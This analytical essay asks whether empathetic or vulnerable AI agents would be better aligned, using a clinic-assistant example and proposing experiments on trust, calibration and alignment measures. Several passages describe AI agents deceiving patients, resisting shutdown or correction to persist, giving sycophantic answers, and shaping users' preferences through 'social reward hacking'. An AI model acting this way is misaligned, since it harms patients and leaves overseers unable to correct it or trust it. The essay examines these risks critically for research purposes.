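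Even if a lack of shared feeling makes people dangerous, it may not make software dangerous. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, finds that psychopaths and AI agents both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, and that both can work out how to reach a goal. But a psychopath has interests of his own and can reconsider his goals, while a standard AI agent pursues goals that others have set. For example, a swindler might lie to a widow because he wants her money, a motive that a clinic's chatbot doesn't have.

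An agent without self-interest can still do harm. Nerantzi compares both psychopaths and AI agents to *homo economicus*, the imaginary person in economics who does whatever best achieves his ends. If a clinic rewards its assistant for short conversations, the assistant could mislead patients to end conversations sooner, without any selfish motive. The comparison therefore points to a real danger, but the obvious remedy is to give the agent a better goal rather than feelings.

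Damasio's work on brain injury suggests another reason to want agents to have feelings. His patient Elliott lost much of his emotional life after a brain tumour and surgery, and then struggled with decisions as small as choosing a doctor's appointment. Damasio thought that without emotion Elliott couldn't give different values to different options. This explains why people need emotions to choose well, but a program with a reward function already gives its options different values, though they may not be the right ones.

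Language models also behave well or badly without any apparent change in what they feel. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, told Crable that a little prompting gets chatbots to act like people with psychopathic, manipulative or narcissistic traits, but that strongly prosocial prompts left them "just kind of neutral". If the same unfeeling model can be polite in one conversation and vicious in the next, its lack of feeling doesn't explain the difference. Feelings might still make good behaviour harder to disrupt, but nobody has shown this in a machine.

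Making an agent vulnerable would also give it the self-interest wrongly assumed in the comparison. In the food-sharing formula, the agent's own need counts twice as much as its partner's. Suppose an assistant using this formula would lose 3 units of health by telling a patient the truth, while she would lose 5 if it lied. It would lie, because her loss would count as only 2.5. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may accept correction more readily because they share our priorities. This is possible, but only if the agent gives our priorities enough weight, which is the original problem.

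### The moral case against feeling with others

The argument for vulnerable machines assumes that affective empathy makes people behave better. The psychologist Paul Bloom disputes this in his 2016 book *Against Empathy*. He compares empathy to a spotlight, which shows one person clearly and leaves everyone else in the dark. People feel more for those who are near, familiar or like themselves, and more for one identifiable victim than for many. Bloom recommends compassion without shared feeling, guided by reasoning about what will help.

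Daniel Batson and colleagues ran one of the experiments behind this view. Participants heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment that would make her more comfortable. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who had been waiting longer or needed the treatment more. Most participants who had imagined how she felt moved her up, while most who had tried to stay objective did not.

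Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found a similar problem when they varied the number of children in need. They asked people to contribute to a treatment that would cost the same in total whether it saved one sick child or eight. When people saw names, ages and photographs, they gave more to the single child than to the group. This is hard to defend, since each shekel would do more good if it helped save eight.

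Jean Decety and Jason Cowell (2014) are less critical of empathy but want researchers to stop treating it as one thing. They argue that affective empathy (sharing another person's emotion), empathic concern and perspective-taking relate to morality in different ways. Shared emotion is especially prone to favouritism, because people's brains tend to respond less to the pain of someone from another group. Concern and perspective-taking can more easily extend to strangers.

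Defenders of empathy reply that people often fail to do what they know is right, and that feeling for someone gets them to act. For example, a person who feels nothing for strangers may agree that they matter but still send them nothing. Nerantzi cites research suggesting that compassion and the wish to avoid guilt are important drivers of moral behaviour, alongside reasoning about principles.

Empathy's limits may also be less fixed than Bloom suggests. Batson and colleagues found that people who imagined the feelings of a young woman with AIDS became more positive about people with AIDS in general. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne found that people felt less for eight suffering children than for one only when they expected to be asked for a donation. People may suppress their feelings to avoid an expensive obligation, and if so, they can learn not to.

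Both sides have a point about humans, but their arguments apply differently to machines. The best argument for empathy in people is that it moves them to act, but engineers can make software act by other means. Software also has no reason to avoid empathy for fear of having to donate money, and it doesn't tire after a hundred patients. However, it may well keep the spotlight problem, because a chatbot usually has only one person's words to work from.

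### When someone else is waiting

Suppose the patient asks the assistant, which can change bookings, to move her biopsy from Thursday to a slot that has just opened on Tuesday. Under the clinic's rules, the slot should go to a man whose scan looks more worrying, but he is asleep and has not written to anyone.

Suppose also, with invented numbers on a common scale, that the earlier date would spare her 5 units of distress, while the longer wait would cause him 9 units of expected harm. An assistant that counted only the feelings of the person it was talking to would calculate a gain of 5 and give her the slot. If it weighed both patients equally, it would calculate a net loss of 4 and leave the slot for him. Sharing her fear would only make the assistant more likely to choose wrongly and give her the slot.

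Imagining the man's fear as well, as a defender of empathy might suggest, would help when there are only two people to consider. With three hundred on the list, the clinic needs a rule about medical urgency, and the assistant needs to follow it even when someone is pleading. The rule could still be wrong, and paying attention to individuals is one way to find out. If the patient mentions that the lump has doubled in size since her scan, her case may be more urgent than her place on the list reflects, and the assistant should tell a doctor.

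The assistant can be fair without being cold. It can tell her that it can't give her the Tuesday slot because the clinic allocates it by urgency, that three more nights of waiting will be hard, and that it can put her on the cancellation list. This will probably comfort her less than an earlier date. It would be a mistake to tell her that she deserved the slot and the system had let her down, because such sycophancy wins trust at the expense of someone who isn't there.

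### Sympathy that costs nothing

The psychologist Anat Perry made a different objection in 2023, arguing that AI can't convey what matters most in human empathy, because people have limited time and energy and choose whom to give them to. A friend who stays up with someone who is frightened shows that this person matters more than sleep. A chatbot offers the same patience to every user, so its sympathy doesn't single anyone out.

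Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argued in 2021 that the obstacle to empathetic AI is one of principle, at least in healthcare. They think a doctor's empathy includes being moved by what happens to the patient, which software can't be. Nerantzi quotes them as saying that AI can only "form analogically inferred presumptions about the psychological states of others". They worry that agents that imitate the other parts of empathy will be prone to manipulation.

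In *In Praise of Empathic AI* (2024), Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron, Jason D'Cruz and Paul Bloom reply that recipients can benefit even if the machine feels nothing. Human empathy is scarce, tiring and biased, while a machine can offer kind words at any hour, even to people whom others avoid. Bloom's praise for empathic machines is less surprising than it seems, because he objected to empathy as a guide to moral decisions, not as a comfort to frightened patients.

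The two sides partly answer different questions. Perry's argument is about what sympathy means, while Inzlicht and colleagues' reply is about what it does for the person who receives it. They conflict at one point, because part of sympathy's benefit comes from its meaning. People feel less heard when they learn that a sympathetic message came from AI. But they still get some benefit from it, and a patient who needs support at two in the morning may have only a chatbot to talk to.

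Whether a machine's empathy is real depends on the kind of empathy. If affective empathy requires feeling, an agent without feelings can't have it, however well it behaves. It may still have cognitive empathy, since working out that someone is afraid doesn't obviously require being afraid. This distinction affects what a chatbot can truthfully tell someone. It can say that waiting for a biopsy is frightening, but "I feel your fear" would probably be false.

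Making a machine vulnerable does not answer Perry's objection, even though a machine with something to lose could give it up for someone. The food-sharing agents risked hunger to feed a partner, but hardly anyone would say that a program with two energy states cared about another in the way a friend does. Sacrifice can be evidence of concern in a creature that already has feelings, but giving a program something to lose does not create that concern.

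### A machine that could suffer

A machine built to be vulnerable may still feel nothing if its "vulnerability" is only a number that a program tries to keep in balance. By the reasoning of the argument for building such machines, it would still be a sociopath, though one with better incentives. But if the number does bring real feeling, engineers have made something that can suffer.

Novelli points out in *Psychopathic Killer Robots!* that an AI with experiences would have moral standing under many moral theories, and that nobody can directly observe another entity's experiences. The clinic might therefore wrong its assistant without knowing it. It could also make the opposite mistake and protect a program that feels nothing, to the detriment of its patients.

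Some of the suffering would be part of the design. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe stress as a signal that an agent's prospects are worsening and that it can't immediately fix the problem, which prompts it to revise its model of the world or its behaviour. An agent with affective empathy would also take on the distress of the people it served. A human nurse goes home after a night of frightened patients, but a clinic could run hundreds of copies of its assistant at once, every night, each sharing someone's fear.

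If developers built a model to dread the end of its existence, replacing it would also become a moral question. Developers now replace models routinely, without considering how the old one might feel. With a model that dreaded its end, they would have a reason to consider this, but the patient's safety might still depend on switching it off.

The main argument for risking building a machine that can be hurt is that agents without feelings can't be relied on to behave well. The human evidence for that is mixed, and the simulated agents began to share when their designers gave some weight to another agent's need. Engineers can try to give weight to patients' needs in the same way without first building a machine that can be hurt.

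## What studies and theory would test the claim?

A single experiment could show whether empathetic behaviour and shared values raise trust, and whether people then place more trust in all advice or only in good advice. It would need to vary the agent's manner, its apparent values and the correctness of its advice independently. None of the experiments described so far varied all three. Testing other parts of the proposal would require studies that last for months or include people who never speak to the agent. Researchers also need a definition of empathy that doesn't already include good conduct, and a measure of alignment beyond user satisfaction. Without both, they can't find out whether empathy improves alignment.

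### The closest existing trials

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) varied a chatbot's tone and the correctness of its answers. They gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three wrongly. For about half the participants, the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The others got the same content in a neutral tone. Everyone could also search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

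Warmth raised the odds that participants agreed with a wrong answer by a factor of 2.1 and with a correct answer by a factor of 1.9, though the effect for correct answers narrowly missed statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers, but the trial suggests that warmth makes people agree more in general, and doesn't show that it makes them worse at telling right from wrong. The warm chatbot also never responded to participants' feelings, so the trial tested friendliness more than empathy.

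A larger experiment by the same three researchers shows why the factors need to vary together. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people that experts had recommended a risk budget for a flood barrier in a fictional city. An assistant then argued against the experts. It was either warm or neutral, and it either did or didn't relate its arguments to the participant's work or hobbies.

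Warmth alone and the personal references alone each made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, but with both, it was about as persuasive as with neither. An experiment that varied only warmth could have missed this interaction. The effects were too small for the sample to detect reliably, so they need replication. Neither change detectably affected people's decisions. In every condition, more than half of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Since neither the experts nor the assistant had a correct answer, the experiment can't show whether people trusted the right adviser.

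### An experiment that separates empathy, values and accuracy

A better experiment would recruit adults waiting for a routine medical appointment, because they have a real worry for an assistant to respond to. A week beforehand, they would rank what matters to them when arranging medical care, such as safety, speed, cost, privacy and making their own decisions. A general values questionnaire would be less suitable because the attempt to match agents to people's general values failed in the hostage study.

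On the day, participants write a few lines to the assistant about their appointment. They then work through 20 cases, choosing between two treatment schedules for a fictional patient and earning a small bonus for each right answer. One schedule is better in every respect, so the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's priorities. But participants have only a minute to compare timetables and fees, so they have a reason to depend on the assistant. They choose a schedule, see the assistant's recommendation, make a final choice and learn whether it was right.

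The researchers vary three things:

- **Style.** The empathetic assistant responds to what the participant wrote and to how the task is going for them. The plain one spends the same number of words on practical remarks.
- **Values.** With each recommendation, the assistant mentions what it considered first, which is either one of the participant's top two priorities or one of their bottom two.
- **Accuracy.** The assistant recommends the better schedule in 14 cases and the worse one in 6.

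The researchers randomly assign participants to one of four combinations of style and values, and every participant sees both right and wrong advice. They should write the recommendations in advance and change only the sentences around them, because telling a live model to be warm can change its answers. When Shi and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a warm prompt, its accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 22%, while its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 39% to 65%. The wrong advice should concern only fictional patients, so that no participant is misled about their own medication.

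These cases can't show whether empathy improves what an agent does, because the recommendations are fixed. A further stage could test this by having participants ask a live assistant to help plan their own appointment, with a nurse checking its suggestions. The assistant would first work out what a random half of the participants are worried about and ask them about it, while asking the rest a practical question in the same tone. Before the study, participants would give the researchers a private list of facts that might affect the plan, such as a fear of needles or missed tablets. The researchers could then count how many of these facts each person tells the assistant.

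To test whether trust leads to disclosure, researchers need to change trust without changing the assistant's tone. They could place most of the assistant's six mistakes early for some participants and late for others. Recent failures lowered trust sharply in the animal-naming experiment, so participants who saw most of the mistakes late should trust the assistant less when they reach the planning stage, even though its overall record is the same.

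| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic behaviour raises trust | The empathetic style raises reported trust and acceptance of advice | Any effect is too small to matter |
| Empathy improves alignment | Working out people's worries leads to plans that better fit the priorities they gave a week earlier | The assistant describes the worries correctly, but its plans fit no better |
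| Alignment raises trust | People trust an assistant more when it puts their priorities first, and trust it more after getting a plan that fits them | Neither the stated priorities nor the better plan affects trust |
| Trust leads to disclosure, which helps the agent | People who saw the mistakes early trust the assistant more, tell it more and get better plans | They trust it more but tell it no more, or tell it more without getting better plans |

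### Checking that the changes worked

All participants should answer the same three questions after the cases: whether the assistant noticed how they felt, whether it cared about the same things they did, and how many of the 20 cases it got right. Ideally, the assistant's style would affect only the first answer, and its stated priorities would affect only the second.

It may be hard to change one impression of an assistant without changing others. In the flood-barrier experiment, references to people's work and hobbies made even the neutral assistant seem warmer. If the empathetic style also makes the assistant's values seem more similar, researchers can still measure the style's total effect on trust, but not how much of that effect comes from perceived similarity. If the style raises people's estimates of how many cases the assistant got right, that would be a separate finding that those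 people mistook kindness for competence, since everyone saw 14 correct recommendations.

The difference in style also has to be large enough. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so even the neutral one scored above the midpoint. The researchers should therefore test the plain assistant on a few people first to check that it seems plain but not rude.

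A scale that includes the word "warm" is not a suitable measure of trust. Yazan and colleagues used separate scales for emotional trust and trust in competence. The two scores were closely correlated (about 0.77), but only trust in competence predicted whether people followed the assistant. They measured trust after the decision, so it may have resulted from following the advice. Measuring trust after ten cases and reliance over the next ten would avoid this problem, though people who trust more may also differ in other ways.

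### A measure of calibration

Higher trust is good only if people direct it at good advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on when people follow AI advice, and argue that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on it appropriately. A simple behavioural measure is:

calibration = % of correct advice accepted − % of wrong advice accepted

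Someone who accepts all the correct advice and none of the wrong advice scores 100 points, while someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0.

Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time on a task with two options, and that an empathetic style makes people accept more of its advice. The acceptance rates in the first two rows are invented, and the rest follows from them:

| | Plain style | Empathetic style |
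|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40% | 65% |
| All advice accepted | 68% | 82.5% |
| Calibration | 40 points | 25 points |
| Final answers that are right | 74% | 73.5% |

In 100 cases, the assistant gives correct advice 70 times and wrong advice 30 times. Each case has only two options, so people who reject wrong advice get the right answer. With the plain style, people accept 56 correct and 12 wrong recommendations and reject the other 18 wrong ones, so they get 56 + 18 = 74 cases right. With the empathetic style, they accept 63 correct and 19.5 wrong recommendations and reject the other 10.5 wrong ones, so they get 73.5 right.

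With the empathetic style, users would make slightly more mistakes and be much worse at spotting bad advice. But a company that tracked only how often people took the advice would see a rise of 14.5 points and might call the style a success.

Accuracy and calibration can also move in opposite directions. If the assistant were right 90% of the time, with the same acceptance rates, the empathetic style would raise the share of right answers from 78% to 84.5%, but calibration would still fall by 15 points. At these acceptance rates, the style increases right answers whenever the assistant is right more than about 71% of the time. If accepting wrong advice did three times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the assistant would have to be right more than 88% of the time for the style to do more good than harm. Researchers should therefore report calibration, final accuracy and the harm done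 by each kind of mistake.

The simple measure is flawed because it can give a positive calibration score to someone who ignores the assistant. If that person gets 70% of cases right alone, they will agree with about 70% of the assistant's correct advice and 30% of its wrong advice, for a score of 40 points. Researchers can avoid this by recording people's answers before they see the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review did. Counting only the cases where the advice differs from the first answer then gives a score of 0 to anyone who ignores the assistant.

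*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses this two-step method but divides the two acceptance rates instead of subtracting them. A ratio can give a high score to people who hardly use the advice. Someone who accepts 10% of correct advice and 2% of wrong advice has a ratio of 5, while someone who accepts 90% and 40% has a ratio of 2.25. The differences, 8 and 50 percentage points, better reflect how much each person gains from the assistant. For numerical answers, such as an estimated waiting time, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes "weight of advice", which measures how far people move their answers towards the advice.

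### How many people the experiment needs

The effect of empathy on trust may be as small as 0.2 standard deviations. The usual formula for the number of people in each of two groups is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For *d* = 0.2 this gives 392, and a slightly more exact calculation gives 394, or 788 people in total. The same 788 people can also test the effect of shared values, because half of each style group gets each version of the assistant's priorities.

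Testing an interaction, such as whether empathy raises trust more when values match, takes more participants than testing whether empathy raises trust overall. Researchers have to estimate the effect of empathy separately for people with matching values and people without, then subtract one estimate from the other. Each estimate uses only half the participants, which doubles its variance, and the subtraction doubles the variance again. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the two effects therefore takes about 3,150 people, four times as many as detecting an overall effect of 0.2. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 12,600.

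Studying calibration needs fewer participants because each one sees both right and wrong advice, which gives each person a score. With only six wrong recommendations, chance alone would typically shift a person's score by about 23 points. If people's true scores also varied by about 20 points, 394 people per group would be enough to detect a fall of 6 points. Detecting the 15-point fall in the example would take about 64 per group.

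The experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis had 309 participants on average, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.32 standard deviations between two groups but not one of 0.2. A non-significant result from such a study is therefore weak evidence that empathy has no effect. With 394 people per group, an estimate near zero would have a 95% confidence interval extending about 0.14 standard deviations on either side. That would rule out an effect of 0.2 and be real evidence against the claim.

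### Months of use, in more than one country

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that much of what scientists know about how people respond to computers comes from single sessions. They describe three features of close relationships: each party's behaviour affects the other, neither is easily replaceable, and past exchanges influence later ones. A long trial should therefore use an assistant that remembers earlier conversations.

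Researchers could randomly assign patients with a long-term condition to use a plain or an empathetic assistant for six months, with both giving the same medical information. A monthly quiz on harmless questions would measure calibration. To study wider effects, they could use outcome measures from the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, such as loneliness and emotional dependence. The analysis should include everyone who was assigned an assistant, because patients who dislike theirs will stop using it, and counting only those who remain would make it look better than it was.

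*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that conversation logs record what users say next but largely miss their private beliefs and later decisions. A patient might thank the assistant warmly and still not take her tablets, so the trial would need interviews and, with patients' consent, pharmacy records as well as logs.

Disclosure may not grow as the proposal expects. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier study by Croes and Antheunis in which people had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. Over time, they liked it less and told it less about themselves. The study dates from 2021, and a current language model might hold people's interest for longer, but a single session could still have given the wrong impression of how people respond over time.

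The amount of empathy matters too, so a trial should compare several levels. If a moderate amount worked best, comparing only none with a lot could miss the benefit. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers steered a model towards or away from seeking a relationship, at several strengths, over 20 daily sessions. A trial could vary empathy in the same way.

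The researchers could also replace the quiz assistant halfway through with a less accurate one that has the same manner, provided participants consented in advance. People with well-calibrated trust would soon start to reject more of its advice. If those with the empathetic assistant took longer to do so, its manner would be making the drop in accuracy harder to notice.

The trial should run in many countries. With only two, researchers couldn't tell whether a difference came from culture, the health system or the local reputation of AI. Local writers should compose the empathetic replies, because a remark that comforts patients in one language may seem intrusive in another. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently, so comparing how often they accept right and wrong advice is safer than comparing their trust scores. In the lupus study, even the gap between patients'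 and specialists' ratings changed with the language of the answers.

### People who never speak to the agent

To measure harm to other people, researchers could pair participants who never meet. Both want the same earlier slot in a paid task, and the rule gives it to whoever would lose more money by waiting. Only one of them can talk to the assistant that allocates the slot. The researchers vary whether this person pleads and whether the assistant responds empathetically, then record how often the assistant breaks the rule and what the other participant loses.

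A more natural version would study real quarrels. Cheng and colleagues measured how willing people were to repair a relationship after talking to a sycophantic chatbot, but not what happened to the other person. Researchers could recruit both people, let one talk to an assistant and ask both a week later whether they had settled the dispute fairly. If the user trusts the assistant more and the other person fares worse, higher trust is not a sign of alignment.

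### Pressure to please, and training that lasts

Agents should also be tested with users who want the wrong answer. Pulipaka and colleagues' ten-turn conversations would suit this. The test should include users who are right as well as users who are wrong, because otherwise an agent that contradicts everybody would look honest. The test also shouldn't be so hard that every model fails. In Shi and colleagues' forced-choice test, GPT-4o-mini still gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time under the best of their prompts, which leaves little room to compare prompts.

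Companies as well as users can put pressure on an agent. To test the effect, researchers could instruct one copy of a model to serve simulated patients and another to fill unpopular appointment slots. In some trials each copy would know the patients' fears, and in others only their medical details. If knowing the fears helps patients in the first case but makes them easier to exploit in the second, the claim that empathy improves alignment would be true only of agents with good goals.

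Researchers should compare any model trained to be empathetic with other models trained on the same conversations. One should learn the original replies, as in Shi and colleagues' experiment, and another should learn cold replies, as in the *Nature* study of warmth training. A third could learn replies that address people's needs in a plain tone. If that model treated people as well as the warm one, the improvement would come from attention to their needs.

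The tests must also go beyond the training scenarios, since self-other overlap training barely changed the smallest model's behaviour in the treasure hunt. Another team should write these tests and withhold them until training is over. The considerate action should be to tell the user something in some tests, and to keep a secret or refuse a request in others, so that a model can't pass by learning one habit. An empathy method would pass if it improved conduct in these new situations by more than the comparison training did.

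Much of the equipment for these studies already exists:

| What to measure | Existing tool | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether patients feel understood | The CARE measure | Covers only perceived empathy |
| Trust in competence, separate from emotional trust | The scales in the flood-barrier experiment | The two scores are closely related |
| Accuracy when users are sad, angry, happy or desperate | EMOFACT, by Shi and colleagues | Tests a model's answers but not people's reactions to them |
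| Firmness and support over a long conversation | FIGS, by Pulipaka and colleagues | Uses simulated users and an automated judge |
| Reliance on right and wrong advice | The two-step tasks reviewed by Raees and Papangelis | Mostly tried on people without relevant expertise |

### Defining empathy without assuming good conduct

If researchers define empathy as understanding people and treating them well, then empathetic agents treat people well by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Rodriguez, Logan and Thangarajah (2026), in *Towards AI-Sympathy Using Agents*, come close to this. They propose a research agenda for teams of people and AI, based on three kinds of "sympathy":

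- AI-sympathy is a person's grasp of how an AI system works and fails.
- Human-sympathy is an AI system's capacity to model, adapt to and respect people's limits, in a way that fits their values.
- Self-sympathy is the system's understanding of its own abilities and limits.

The principles for human-sympathy include supporting people's goals without manipulation. This is a sensible aim for engineers, but it means that an agent that understood people perfectly and manipulated them would not have human-sympathy, so its behaviour could never count as evidence against the idea. If a skilled swindler couldn't meet a definition, the definition already includes some of the good conduct that the proposal is supposed to explain. Researchers can avoid this problem by separately measuring what an agent works out about a person, how it talks to her and whether its actions serve her.

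Self-sympathy is easier to test and may improve calibration more than kindness does. In an example from Rodriguez and colleagues, a drone searching a collapsed building warns rescuers that dust has made its sensors unreliable. Their paper proposes the idea without testing it, but the 20-case experiment could include an assistant that flags its least certain recommendations. If the flags tended to mark wrong advice, people would accept less of it, whereas an empathetic remark doesn't indicate which advice is wrong.

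### Measuring alignment without relying on approval

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. It also found that 82% used preferences in place of values, usually by having a person or another model choose between two model outputs, and that 91% did not say which group's values they meant.

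Some of this is unsurprising, because every paper in the sample cited at least one of four influential works, three of which are about training models on human preferences or feedback. The raters agreed more often about whether a paper relied on preferences (86% of the time) than about whether it defined values (75%), so the 82% figure for preferences is more reliable than the 79% figure for definitions. Even so, the criticism applies to much of the research on empathetic agents, where a frightened patient, for example, may prefer a reply that puts her at risk.

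Asking her again later would help, but by then the assistant may have changed what she wants. Kirk and colleagues call for "socioaffective alignment", which means aligning an AI system with people's goals while accounting for how the system and its user influence each other. Ordinary methods treat a person's goals as fixed and her feedback as a fair judgement of whether the system meets them, but in a long relationship the system can influence both. Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for when an AI system uses social cues to shape users' preferences and perceptions in ways that earn it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harm the users' long-term well-being.

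Suppose an assistant encourages a patient to bring her worries to it instead of to her husband. In January she would rate this arrangement 3 out of 10. By June she has grown used to it and rates it 8. The assistant looks well aligned if it is judged by her June preferences, but it helped create those preferences.

No single measure can distinguish an agent that serves people from one that only pleases them. Researchers could record people's priorities before they meet the agent and compare later changes with those of a randomly chosen group that doesn't use it. They could also tell people what the agent did and what else it could have done, then ask them to judge its conduct. They could track health, money and friendships without relying on people's approval of the agent, though somebody would still have to decide how much each matters. An agent that scores well on satisfaction but badly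 on most of the other measures is probably only pleasing people.

### A causal model of trust and disclosure

People who trust an agent may tell it more, but a correlation between trust and disclosure has other explanations. A kind tone may encourage people to talk whether or not they trust the agent. Anxious people may both trust more and talk more. Someone who has already confided in an agent may decide that it must be trustworthy, because doubting it would be uncomfortable.

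To separate these explanations, researchers need to change one step at a time. They can change trust by varying when mistakes occur, as in the 20-case experiment. They can change disclosure by offering some people a real guarantee that the agent will delete the conversation, though this may also raise trust. They can test whether disclosure improves the agent's conduct by letting it use what people said in some cases and not in others.

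Changing one step at a time also makes the studies feasible. Suppose empathy raises trust by 0.2 standard deviations, and that each one-standard-deviation rise in trust raises disclosure by 0.3, as each such rise in disclosure does alignment. Empathy would then improve alignment through trust and disclosure by only 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.018 standard deviations. Detecting that directly would take about 48,000 people per group. If better alignment in turn raised trust at the same rate, repeating the loop indefinitely would add less than 3% to the original rise in trust. These figures are invented and assume simple proportional effects, but with effects of this size, all four claims could be true and the loop as a whole would still make little difference.

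### A rule for conflicting values

McKinlay and colleagues include the balancing of different groups' demands in their definition of alignment, but a test also needs a rule for how to balance them. Suppose the clinic has two possible policies for worried patients who write at night, and the numbers show how good each policy is for the people affected, on an invented common scale:

| Policy | Worried patients | Patients with emergencies | Sum | Product | Worse-off group |
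|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send every worried patient to the nurse | 9 | 2 | 11 | 18 | 2 |
| Send only those who may be in danger | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

Maximising the sum favours sending everyone to the nurse, while maximising the product, or the position of the worse-off group, favours sending only those who may be in danger. The same assistant, behaving the same way, could therefore pass one laboratory's alignment test and fail another's. Researchers should publish their rule before collecting data, and patients, relatives and nurses should have a say in it because the result will affect them.

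The rule must also cover conflicts within one person. Kirk and colleagues ask whether an AI system should satisfy people's immediate preferences or challenge them for their long-term benefit, and how to weigh the two. At two in the morning, the patient may want the assistant to stop asking about her tablets, but later she may be glad that it asked again. The researchers have to decide before the study begins how much weight to give each of these judgements.
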